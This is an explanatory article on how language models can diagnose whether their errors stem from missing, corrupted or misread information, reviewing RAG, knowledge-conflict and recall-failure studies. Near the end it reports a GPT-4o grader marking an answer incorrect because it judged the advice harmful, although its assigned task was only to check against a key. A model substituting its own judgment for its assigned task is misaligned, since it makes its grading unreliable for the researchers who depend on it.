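# Training language models to diagnose whether their errors came from missing, corrupted or misread information

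## Missing, corrupted and misread information

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. It may answer a question wrongly because it lacked the fact it needed, because someone gave it a false one, or because it had the right fact available but used it badly. Self-diagnosis is a model's statement of which of these caused its own error. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether models can do this, whether training makes them better at it, and how to check the result. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from small models whose weights anyone can download.

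The right repair depends on what caused the error. If a company retrains its model when the error came from an outdated page in its search index, it will get the same wrong answer again. *CARE* (2026) describes a way to improve customer-service agents using their own failures. It puts a separate attribution step between confirming a failure and learning from it, because a confirmed failure does not by itself show that the model needs to change.

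### Where an answer's information comes from

A language model draws on parametric knowledge and context. Parametric knowledge is what it learned in training, stored in its weights, the numbers that define the network. Context is everything in the input when it answers, including the user's words, instructions, documents and tool results. Parametric knowledge changes only when the model is retrained, while context can change with every request.

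For facts that change often or may be missing from the model's training data, developers commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents and gives them to the model before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced a system by this name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, retrieved the five or ten that best matched a question, and joined each passage to the question as input for BART, a model with 400 million parameters. They could update what the system could answer by replacing the document collection, without retraining.

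A model can combine information from its weights and from retrieved passages, and its output does not show which source an answer came from. On one set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Those correct answers came from the weights or from clues in the passages.

Documents in a model's context can also contradict the knowledge stored in its weights. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) gives updated facts as a common reason, since documents can reflect changes in the world that the weights do not. Researchers call such a contradiction a knowledge conflict. The usual classification, which *MillStone* (2025) credits to a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, also covers contradictions between two parts of the context and within the knowledge stored in the weights.

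### One wrong answer, four histories

Suppose a shop refunds full-price items for 30 days and sale items for 14. A customer who bought a full-price kettle asks how long they have to get a refund. The shop's assistant, a RAG system, answers "14 days". Here are four ways this could have happened.

The search step returned only the delivery page and the opening hours, and the shop's policy was not in the model's training text either. The model still answered 14, perhaps because many shops use that figure. This error comes from missing information, meaning that the fact needed for a correct answer was neither stored in the model nor present in its input. Supplying the policy fixes the error, but asking the model to reread its documents can't, because none of them contains the number.

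Information is corrupted when the model receives a false, altered, outdated or poisoned statement and its wrong answer depends on that statement. In one example, the search step found the refund policy, but someone had changed 30 to 14 in the stored copy, which the model read accurately. Somebody has to correct the document, because reading it more carefully would lead to the same mistake.

The model received the complete, correct policy but answered from the wrong line, the one about sale items. This is misread information, which covers every case where the correct information was available and the model overlooked it, misunderstood it, overrode it or reasoned badly from it. The model can correct the error by rereading the policy and checking which goods each line covers.

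The model again received the complete, correct policy, but it answered 14 days because training had left a strong association between refunds and that number. This error also counts as misread information, since the model overrode a correct document. Making the model reread the page and answer from it corrects the answer to 30 days.

The customer sees the same two words each time, but the cases differ in how a change would affect the answer. The table shows the expected effect of each repair, assuming it works as intended.

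| History | Add the true policy | Correct the retrieved copy | Make the model reread | Delete the sale-items line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieved | 30 | nothing to correct | 14 | nothing to delete |
| Altered copy | unclear: two copies now disagree | 30 | 14 | 14 |
| Wrong line | already there | nothing to correct | 30 | 30 |
| Memory over document | already there | nothing to correct | 30 | 14 |

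According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. Airline employees later told Moffatt that Air Canada did not allow this. Here too, the wrong advice and the true rule are both on record, but they are consistent with a policy page that was missing, outdated, or correct but misread.

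Someone with access to the system's logs can diagnose the error better than the customer can. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) traces failures in systems of several cooperating models. It attributes an error to a step if that step received valid inputs and still produced a wrong output, and otherwise to something upstream. In the shop example, the model would be responsible for reading the wrong line and for letting its memory override what it was given, and the investigator would trace the other two errors back to the search index.

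Models make errors both when information is missing and when they fail to use information they have, in proportions that seem to depend on the model. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted the errors of RAG systems by whether the retrieved text held enough to answer the question. Large models of the time, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did well when the text was sufficient but often gave a wrong answer when it was not. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 frequently failed even with sufficient text. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 failures by four models of 360 million to 7 billion parameters, all with the passage containing the answer in the input. In 61% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and in another 24% the model declined to answer or hedged. An automatic procedure sorted these failures,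 and low overlap shows that the model did not use the passage but does not explain why.

### Cause as a difference between two runs

Reading the log can still lead to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose the model that read the altered copy would have answered 14 days whatever the document contained, because its weights favour that answer so strongly. The log shows a false document and a matching false answer, so a reader would reasonably blame the document. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label assigned by reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They ask for a second run that starts from the same state and differs only in the proposed cause.

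Their demand rests on an old philosophical idea, that "c caused e" means roughly that e would not have occurred if c had not occurred. The best-known version of this counterfactual theory is David Lewis's from 1973, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* records. By this definition, something is a cause of a model's error if changing it alone would have prevented the error. Removal tests apply the definition by rerunning the model without a piece of information, and restoration tests apply it by supplying or correcting one.

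Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, wrote the idea down for teams of language-model agents that take turns at a task. Let τ be the record of a run, and let Z(τ) equal 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the action that agent i took at step t with a correct one, keep all the earlier steps, let the later ones adjust, and call the new record τ′. The mistake at (i, t) is a "decisive error" if

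Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

In the kettle example, τ is the run that ended with "14 days", and τ′ is the same run with the document restored or the line reread.

One comparison is rarely enough to confirm a diagnosis, because a model picks its words partly at random and may get the answer right on a second try with nothing changed. Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this effect in *ReplayRCA*, using a simulated retailer's back office where agents handle refunds amid outdated policies, memos that are easy to leave unread and false claims in customers' tickets. After a failed run, they restored the state before a chosen step, substituted one action, and let the agent continue five times. They also ran five continuations with the original action left in place and subtracted their success rate from that of the altered runs. The subtraction was necessary because the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time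 when they replayed its original action at a randomly chosen step.

### Several causes, and facts the model cannot reach

Under this definition, an error can have more than one cause. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step would have prevented the error, so both count as causes. Zhang and colleagues follow the convention of naming the earliest decisive error. This is reasonable for debugging, but the choice of step also affects how the error is categorized. At step 40, the policy was missing from the agent's context because the agent itself had not opened it.

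The opposite difficulty arises when two sufficient causes coincide. If the stored copy reads 14 and the model would also answer 14 from memory, then correcting only the copy or erasing only the memory changes nothing. Testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither is a cause. Philosophers call a related problem preemption, where a backup would have produced the same effect anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts about how the theory handled such cases led Lewis to a fairly radical revision of it. An engineer can change both things together and check whether the answer changes. Any scheme that forces each error into exactly one category will mislabel some of them. Where feasible, *CARE* varies the model, its instructions and its tools independently, and it keeps a label for "multi-cause or unknown" when no single cause can be isolated.

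Recall failures also fit the categories poorly. In a recall failure, a model has stored a fact but does not produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the band Oasis, whose first gig was at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly answer where Oasis first played but fail to answer which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The fact is not missing, because the model has stored it, and "misread" fits badly because the fact was not in the context. Supplying a document that states the fact is the usual repair, but it helps whether or not the model had stored the fact, so its success does not distinguish the two cases. Rewording the question without adding information can distinguish them, if the new wording brings out the right answer.

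A model may still have a fact that no rewording of the prompt elicits. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) concede in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that an outsider cannot verify whether a model has a piece of knowledge, since the fact may be stored but unreachable, or absent from training. They therefore count a fact as accessible only when some equivalent prompt elicits it.

They also asked 24 researchers who had been first authors on papers about hallucination, a model's fluent but false output, which dimensions matter most for classifying it. Respondents could choose several. Knowledge availability, meaning whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies what it has, was chosen by 79.2%. Causal origin, meaning whether the error arises from the training data or during generation, was chosen by 75.0%. The sample is tiny, and neither option separates out errors caused by a false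 document in the context. Still, research practice seems to lag behind these opinions. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues audited, 15% concluded that the model needed outside knowledge, and most of those had never tested whether the error persisted after a change of wording.

### Noticing, locating, naming and fixing

Studies of how models handle their own mistakes often treat four abilities as one. In the shop example, noticing means recognising that "14 days" is wrong. Locating means finding the step where the run went wrong, such as the search or the final reading of the page. Naming the cause means stating that someone had altered the stored copy. Fixing means giving the correct answer, 30. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. If told that its answer is wrong, it might guess 30 without being able to identify what misled it. Or it might correctly report that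 it never received the policy, but still be unable to give the number.

*CORRECT* (2025) distinguishes the coarse judgement that a run failed from the finer one of which agent and step began the failure. The finer judgement was hard for the models of early 2025. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best automated accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Three human experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures and were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels. As part of this work, they visited the websites an agent had browsed to check whether a site lacked the information or the agent had failed to retrieve it.

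Even late-2026 models that are good at locating an error are not always good at fixing it. Canale and Soulis had 13 models examine 62 failed runs. GPT-6 Astra picked the same step as most other models in 87% of the runs, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth on whether its fix worked. The ranking by fixes is uncertain, since no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Across all 13 models, however, the two scores correlated at only 0.43.

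The same experiment shows that a model can name the cause of a failure without knowing the answer. Some tasks hid information in photographs, and two of the models could process only text. These two did about as well on those tasks as the models that could process images, because in roughly half of the failures the agent had never opened the photograph. A model only had to recognise this to choose the right repair, which was to make the agent open it.

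When studies do name causes, their categories seldom match missing, corrupted and misread information. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, sampled ten answers per question from Llama3-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, and had another model, o1-mini, attribute the disagreement among them to an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap or both. They checked the attribution by clarifying the question and seeing whether the disagreement shrank. The check follows the counterfactual definition, but their "knowledge gap" includes both failing to retrieve a fact and failing to apply it, so it combines missing and misread information. In addition, o1-mini was judging other models. When the diagnoser, meaning whatever names the cause, is a person, a program or a second model, its success is not evidence that a model can diagnose itself.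 *Failure as a Process* (2026) attributes 30.7% of the decisive errors of coding agents to false premises, meaning that the agent acted on an assumption it had not verified, and separates these from errors where the agent lacked the knowledge or skill. An agent could form a false premise by not opening a file, relying on a stale document or reading carelessly, so this category could include all three causes.

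Correcting an answer without identifying the cause of the error does harm when the correction is used for training. Suppose the shop trains its model to answer 30 in the run where the search step never found the policy. The model then learns to state a number it had no grounds for, and it will do the same for the next shop. *CARE* guards against this by recording the point where the model went wrong and requiring any corrective guidance to use only the information available at that point.

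## Closed-book tests of absent and unused knowledge

A closed-book test asks a model a factual question without giving it any documents. Since there is no document to be false or misread, the two main explanations for a wrong answer are that the model never stored the fact or that it stored the fact but did not produce it. Researchers try to tell these apart by asking the question again under different conditions. If the model then answers correctly, they conclude that it had already stored the fact.

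In all of these experiments, a researcher or a grading program that already has the correct answer diagnoses the error. Nobody asks the model why it went wrong. The labels still matter for self-diagnosis, because scoring a model's claim that it "didn't know" requires an independent way to establish what it knew.

### Errors on facts the model had just answered correctly

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) introduces a procedure called WACK, for "Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge". The researchers applied it to three small open models, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using short-answer questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered each question six times, after three worked examples. One answer used greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable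 next token (a word or part of a word) at every step. For the other five, the model picked tokens partly at random. The researchers counted a fact as known if all six answers contained the correct string. If none did, they labeled the error HK−, a hallucination without the knowledge. They set aside the questions in between, about 5% of the total.

They then asked the known questions again with different lead-ins. One told the model to be factual and precise. Another put the request in the voice of a persona, such as an anxious grandmother. A third, full of typos, described a weak student called Bob who only needs to pass a test. The harshest, "snowballing", placed three wrong question-and-answer pairs before the real question, such as one giving helium as the element with the symbol H. They labeled a wrong answer at this stage HK+, meaning that the model hallucinated despite having the knowledge.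 For example, when told to be factual and precise, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the arctic fox.

The models answered between 4% and 24% of the known questions incorrectly, depending on the model, the question set and the lead-in. Snowballing caused the most errors, but even with the truthful instruction, the models got 4% to 12% of known questions wrong. That lead-in also had one worked example instead of three, which may have caused some of the errors.

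The snowballing errors fit the HK+ label awkwardly. The researchers gave the model false statements, and its wrong answer depended on them. This matches the definition of corrupted information, even though the statements were about other questions. An error can evidently be a case of both unused knowledge and corrupted information.

Diagnosing one model's errors is also little help in diagnosing another's. Among facts that both models in a pair knew, the overlap between their HK+ errors was only 0.1 to 0.36, where 1 means identical sets.

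### Does the label predict the repair?

If HK+ and HK− errors have different causes, the same repair should work on one and fail on the other. Simhi and colleagues tested this on up to 500 errors of each kind per setting by adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for answers that are "entirely factual and precise, regardless of any issues in the text". Depending on the setting, this repaired 9% to 51% of the HK+ errors and 0.8% to 3.2% of the HK− errors. They suspect that the few repaired HK− errors were mislabeled.

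This gap appeared in every model and setting, but part of it comes from how the questions were selected. A question counted as HK+ if the model answered it correctly six times out of six under one lead-in and wrongly under another, so almost any further change to the prompt should bring back some of the correct answers. A second wording of the same request worked about as well, but an irrelevant sentence of similar length would be a more informative control. Even with the added sentence, most HK+ errors remained in nearly every setting.

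Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tried to repair errors without adding words to the prompt. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations behind correct answers, subtracted the average behind wrong ones, and added the difference to the model's activations while it was answering. This technique, called steering, repaired 13% to 21% of HK+ errors on TriviaQA and 5% to 7% of HK− errors. They argue that steering can only succeed where the model has stored the fact, since it adds no outside information. That seems too strong, because steering a model away from one guess can lead it to the right answer by luck, which could account for some of the repaired HK− errors. Still, steering repaired a larger share of HK+ errors in all three models and under all four lead-ins, which no longer included snowballing.

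*HACK* also classified errors by the model's certainty. The researchers measured certainty in three ways, the simplest being the probability the model gave to the first token of its answer. Between 9% and 43% of HK+ errors were made with high certainty, and these recurred across differently worded prompts more often than HK+ errors in general. A model can also be confidently wrong when it lacks the knowledge, perhaps because its training text contained a falsehood. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to the cause of an error. If a model reported "I didn't know" whenever its certainty was low and "I misused what I knew" whenever it was high, both reports would often be wrong.

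The activations contain some information about the cause of an error. In the 2024 study, Simhi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, to sort answers into correct, HK+ and HK−. The probe was right 60% to 70% of the time in the snowballing setting and around 50% in the milder ones, compared with a third for guessing. This signal is too weak to diagnose individual errors, and the probe's ability to read it doesn't show that it influences what the model reports.

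### Encoded facts that the model does not recall

WACK tests whether a model can answer the same question under a more favorable prompt. Calderon and colleagues, whose study of recall failures supplied the Oasis example, use a more lenient test of whether a fact is stored. They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could reproduce each one in the context where it had probably appeared in training. The model received the source text up to the point where the answer appears, and either completed the sentence or answered a question at the end of the passage. The researchers also asked about each fact without the passage, using two wordings of a question that ran in the same direction as the source text and two wordings of the reverse question.

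Each model gave eight answers to every question. Let g(q) be the share of correct answers to question q, leaving out the few that a grading model could not judge as right or wrong. Then a fact is

encoded, if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two passage tasks;

known, if g(q) > 0.5 for all four bare questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, both frontier models when the study ran, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. Letting the models write out intermediate reasoning before answering cut this to 11% or 12%. In smaller models, more of the errors came from facts the model had not encoded. These encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 23% in the 27-billion version, while recall failures became a larger share of the errors.

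The gap between encoding and recall is larger for obscure facts than for popular ones. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the obscure ones. A wrong answer about an obscure subject is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it seems, at least for a large model and a subject with a Wikipedia page.

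GPT-5 also recalled more encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text (82.9%) than when it reversed that order (74%). With four options to choose from, models did no worse on the reversed questions, which suggests that they could recognise answers they did not produce. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect in 104 statistical tests, so it may be less useful for exposing recall failures. This does not quite contradict the WACK results, because the tests compared whole distributions of scores, where answers that flipped from right to wrong could cancel those that flipped the other way, and because WACK changed the surrounding prompt but not the question.

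The 26% to 34% may partly reflect how the terms are defined, since a fact counts as "encoded" if the model gets a majority of attempts right on one question, but as "known" only if it does so on four. Suppose a model had a 60% chance of a right answer on every attempt, with or without the passage. It would get a majority right on any single question 59% of the time. If the questions were independent, it would count as having encoded 84% of the facts and as knowing 12%, which would look like a large recall problem even though the passage had no effect. Real models are probably much less erratic than this, and Calderon and colleagues report that their findings hold under other thresholds. Still, the definition of "known" is demanding, because a model that can say where Oasis first played, but not which band first played there, does not count as knowing the fact.

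The passage could also help a model infer an answer it never stored. The researchers tried to prevent this by having a language model discard guessable completions and turning off thinking during the encoding test.

The effect of thinking is some evidence that the encoding label separates facts a model has stored from facts it lacks. In models built to reason before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the unencoded ones. If thinking only improved the models' guesses, it should have helped more evenly. The researchers also checked whether thinking helped by producing more varied answers, and found that the answers became more consistent. They acknowledge that a model lacking a fact may also lack the related facts from which it could work the answer out, but they think this explanation is less likely than improved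 recall because each question turned on a single simple fact.

### The first token as a hint

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models a much smaller hint than a Wikipedia passage. They started each reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions. The main results exclude questions with single-token answers, because the hint would be the whole answer. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. It also made some correct answers wrong, 4% of them in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but every model's overall accuracy rose. A random first token lowered accuracy in all 16 models.

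A first token gives away information about the answer. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may well guess Paris if told that it starts with "P". Sok and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they call the corrected errors "cue-recoverable" until further tests show that they are recall failures.

One test removed the hint and had the model reason through each question 16 times. Llama-3.1 8B answered correctly at least once for 77% of its cue-recoverable errors, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B version, the figures were 62% and 47%. So the hint tends to work on questions the model could have answered without it, but the tendency is moderate, and one correct answer in 16 attempts is a lenient standard.

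In their other test, they paired questions whose answers are of the same type, such as two cities, and gave the model each question with the first token of its own answer and, separately, with the first token of its partner's answer. They used only questions where the correct start was missing from the model's leading candidates, and compared pairs where the model had given the right and wrong starts similar probabilities. If the hint only narrowed the options, the model should continue both starts with equal confidence. The four models tested continued the correct start more confidently on 60% to 67% of the questions, where chance would give 50%. On average, then, the models respond to something about the correct answer beyond its type, but the preference is weak evidence about any single question.

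This preference is hard to exploit without the answer key. The researchers had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose among the results by its own scores. The candidates included a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but accuracy rose only about as much as with beam search, a standard method that tracks several likely answers at once. The model usually scored its own wrong start above the right one. This matters for self-diagnosis because a researcher with the answer key can see that the error was recoverable, while the model's own scores favor the wrong answer.

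### Asking about the fact on its own

A model may also state a fact correctly when asked directly and get it wrong halfway through a longer piece of reasoning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, looked for such cases in 2,500 problems from a mathematics dataset, solved by two versions of Qwen3-4B. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did the inspecting:

1. It judged whether the final answer was correct.
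2. If not, it located the faulty step and decided whether the step conflicted with the context or contained a factual error.
3. For a factual error, it rewrote the fact as a standalone question.
4. The small model answered that question without the earlier reasoning. A wrong answer meant a knowledge gap, and a right one meant that the reasoning around the fact had caused the error.

Nearly 70% of the samples with hallucinations involved facts that the small model could state on its own. For the instruction-tuned version, these errors made up 22.8% of all samples, compared with 3.8% for knowledge gaps. The proportions depend somewhat on the judge. When GPT-OSS-120B repeated the inspection for that version, known-fact errors fell from 68% to 59% of the wrong answers but were still the largest group.

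The standalone question differs from the original problem in more than its context. Its author has already seen the mistake, so the question directs the model to the exact point at issue. In mathematics, the model may also answer correctly by working something out when it has nothing else to do, rather than by recalling stored knowledge.

The researchers then trained the instruction-tuned version with rewards for correct answers and for steps that agreed with its other attempts at the same problem. Known-fact errors fell by about a quarter. Knowledge gaps also fell, by about a sixth from a very small base. Training that acted only on unused knowledge should have left them unchanged.

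Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, retested facts in four larger models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each with two levels of reasoning. Each of the 2,925 questions in their Scientist QA test describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks which person it is. Two further questions, asked separately, check whether the model has the deciding facts about each candidate.

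Error rates ran from 2.5% for Gemini to 37.2% for DeepSeek, both at the lower reasoning level. The models had answered both separate questions correctly in 36% to 80% of their errors, and both wrongly in at most 5.5%. This split is only limited evidence against missing knowledge as the cause. In the remaining 20% to 59% of errors, the model got one separate question right and one wrong, so a missing fact could still be the cause. The 80% figure is for Gemini, which answered both separate questions correctly for about 98% of the whole test, so most of its errors were bound to fall in that group whatever their cause. In every configuration, errors were more common when at least one deciding fact seemed to be missing. Claude at its higher reasoning level went wrong on 2.6% of questions when it seemed to have both facts and on 28.9% when it did not.

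With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. This shows that the models can compare two profiles when they have them, but it doesn't show whether they had stored the facts beforehand.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that are frequent in training text and override the deciding fact. On the simplest version of this explanation, models should make more errors when the wrong scientist is the more famous of the two, but they made fewer when Hu and colleagues checked. They now think the more likely cause is associations between a person and a particular award, institution or field, but they could not inspect the training data to confirm this.

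A companion test of 500 everyday choices puts the deciding information in the question, so the model always has it available. A typical trap question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, when walking would leave the car at home. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. These errors can be classed as misread information without a retest.

### When does a right answer count as knowledge?

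Apart from the everyday choices, all of these experiments rest on one inference: if the model gives the right answer under some other prompt, it had the fact when it failed. Hints are one weakness of that inference, and luck is another. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of being right on each attempt, whatever it said on the others. The probability that it passes then depends heavily on the rule:

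| Chance of being right per attempt | All of 6 right | None of 6 right | At least 1 of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | under 1% | 89% | 28% |
| 10% | under 1% | 53% | 81% |
| 25% | under 1% | 18% | 99% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% | over 99% |
| 90% | 53% | under 1% | over 99% |

If a model produces a fact one time in ten, six attempts would put it under HK− slightly more often than not, while 16 attempts would usually reveal it. Whether the model counts as having the fact therefore depends partly on the number of attempts. The lenient rule also rewards guessing, since a model choosing blindly among four options would succeed at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. Kim and colleagues' rule, which counts a fact as accessible if some equivalent prompt elicits it, has the same problem unless the number of prompts is limited.

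For small models on trivia questions, the boundary seems to move less than the table might suggest. In *HACK*, only 3% to 5% of questions got both right and wrong answers. Simhi and colleagues also varied the number of samples, the randomness, the answer length and the worked examples, and found that pairs of configurations agreed on 92% to 94% of labels on average. Agreement was lowest, at about 80%, when they removed the worked examples.

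On TriviaQA, the milder lead-ins produced HK+ errors on 4% to 6% of known questions, which is no larger than the average disagreement over which questions were known. The two quantities are also closely related, because both can reflect an answer that changed with the prompt. If a model answers correctly with worked examples and wrongly without them, one researcher could report an unstable label and another could report an error despite knowledge.

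A model can also answer wrongly when it has the relevant knowledge. WACK allowed five tokens per answer, which leaves no room for reasoning, and both Calderon and colleagues and Sok and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall many answers they miss when asked directly. The model presumably stores some HK− facts that it can't produce in a five-token reply. The share of errors labeled HK− is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the share caused by absent knowledge, at least where the grading is accurate.

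Repeating a question does not rule out a habitual guess. Suppose a model knows nothing about any particular shop and answers "14 days" to every question about refunds. For a shop where 14 days is right, all six answers would be correct and WACK would classify the policy as known. If the model then answered "30 days" after a different lead-in, the mistake would count as HK+, although the model never knew the policy. The risk is greater when questions have fewer possible answers. With two possible answers each, blind guesses on a pair of questions are both right a quarter of the time. The paired hints of Sok and colleagues suggest a control that most of these studies lack, which is to ask the same question about several shops with different refund periods and credit the model with knowledge only if its answer changes with the shop.

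## Experiments with conflicting, false and insufficient documents

To study how a model uses a document, researchers put one in its context and control what it contains. Closed-book tests include no document, so they cannot show what a model does with a false one. The document may contradict something the model learned in training, correct a mistake the model makes without it, or omit a fact needed to answer the question. Because researchers know what they changed in the document, they can usually tell what made the answer change.

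### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict by where the two contradictory statements are. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) restates the definitions.

*Conflicts in Texts* gives an example of a conflict between context and memory. A document names Matt Garman as head of Amazon Web Services, a post he took up in June 2024, but the model's memory has Andy Jassy in the job.

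In a conflict of context against context, the retrieved documents contradict each other. The shop's search step might return both the current 30-day policy and an old 14-day version. *Conflicts in Texts* cites a finding that Google searches returned contradictory evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions.

In a conflict within a model's memory, the model answers the same question differently when the wording changes. It might tell a customer that they have 30 days to return a kettle, but answer 14 days if they ask when the refund period ends. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes such conflicts mainly to contradictions in the training data and counts only two notable earlier studies of them.

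These categories describe the information a model has, and they do not settle what caused an error. In a conflict of context against memory, the cause also depends on which source was right and which one the answer followed:

| Document | Memory | Answer follows the document | Answer follows memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Correct | Wrong: corrupted information | Correct |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong: misread information |
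| False | Wrong in another way | Wrong: corrupted information | Wrong: missing information |

In the bottom right cell, the correct fact was in neither place, and the false document played no part in the error.

### How a conflict experiment works

The experimenter first establishes what the model believes, then writes a passage that contradicts the belief, and finally counts how often the answer follows each source. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, used a very small version of this design. Their prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. "Warsaw" counts as an answer from memory and "London" as an answer from context. They searched the first ten tokens of the reply for either city, and checked this against a direct comparison of probabilities, in which the model favors memory if

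P(Warsaw | prompt) > P(London | prompt).

Experimenters sometimes don't check whether a model knows the right answer before they give it a false one, and this can mislead them. When the prompt named a false author for a book, the smaller models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested almost never gave the real one. But the GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, could not name any of the authors even when the prompt contained no false statement, so their answers don't show that they trusted the prompt over their own knowledge.

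*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used a stricter standard for what a model believes. It counted an answer as the model's own only if the model gave it under several wordings and also rejected the alternative. A single yes-or-no question would not be enough, because models tend to agree with whatever the user asserts.

### Early results

Longpre and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They took questions whose answer is a name and replaced that name throughout the supporting document with another, as *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes. The models of the time often still gave the original name.

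In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie and colleagues found that models changed their answers more readily. According to a review by Sun and colleagues, the models often did so when the contradicting evidence was strong and convincing. The two studies used different models, but the type of evidence may also explain part of the difference in results. When a name is swapped, the other details in the document still describe the original person, whereas Xie and colleagues had a language model write coherent support for the false answer. They also found confirmation bias, with models favoring evidence that agreed with their existing answers.

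*ConflictBank* (2024) extended the method to a large set of claims drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. According to *MillStone*'s summary of the results, models were highly receptive to outside evidence, and plausible falsehoods close to what they had learned confused them more than blatant errors did. Larger models also favored whichever evidence came later. In contrast, *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) found that seven models consistently favored earlier evidence on 5,781 examples of contradictions within the context. The order of the evidence evidently affects the answer, but whether earlier or later evidence is favored seems to depend on the models and the test.

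*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models were good at recognising that a conflict existed but struggled to pinpoint the conflicting passage.

### Tasks and instructions

Most early experiments asked the model to answer from a passage. Sun and colleagues varied the task while keeping the contradiction the same. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Mistral, OLMo2 and Qwen2.5 families, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For each belief, they prepared a passage that agreed with it, a plausible contradiction and an implausible one. For example, if a model believed that debris from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible contradiction attributed them to Mars's gravity and the implausible one attributed them to a dance party.

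In one task, the model had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2 kept to its own belief 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. In another task, the model had to set its beliefs aside and answer from the passage alone. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. In both tasks, the source it was supposed to ignore influenced its answers. Contradictions made little difference when models only had to copy a sentence out of the text.

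These scores measure how well a model follows an instruction, not whether its answers are true. Sun and colleagues took the plausible contradictions from sets of questions that can have more than one acceptable answer. In some of the 66% of cases where GPT-5.2 abandoned its belief, it may have switched to an answer that was just as good. An investigator who labeled all of those cases as corrupted information would then be wrong about some of them.

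When the task called for using the passage, repeating its text helped models about as much as adding an explanation of why their belief was mistaken, and sometimes more.

The same study used GPT-4o to judge whether answers matched a key that followed the passage. On 50 examples, its agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale that corrects for chance, compared with 0.90 between the humans. One passage recommended putting motor oil on a sore tooth, and GPT-4o marked an answer that repeated this as incorrect because the advice was harmful, although its task was only to check the answer against the key. Many studies that label the causes of errors rely on similar graders, and what a grader learned in training can bias its judgments most where document and memory disagree.

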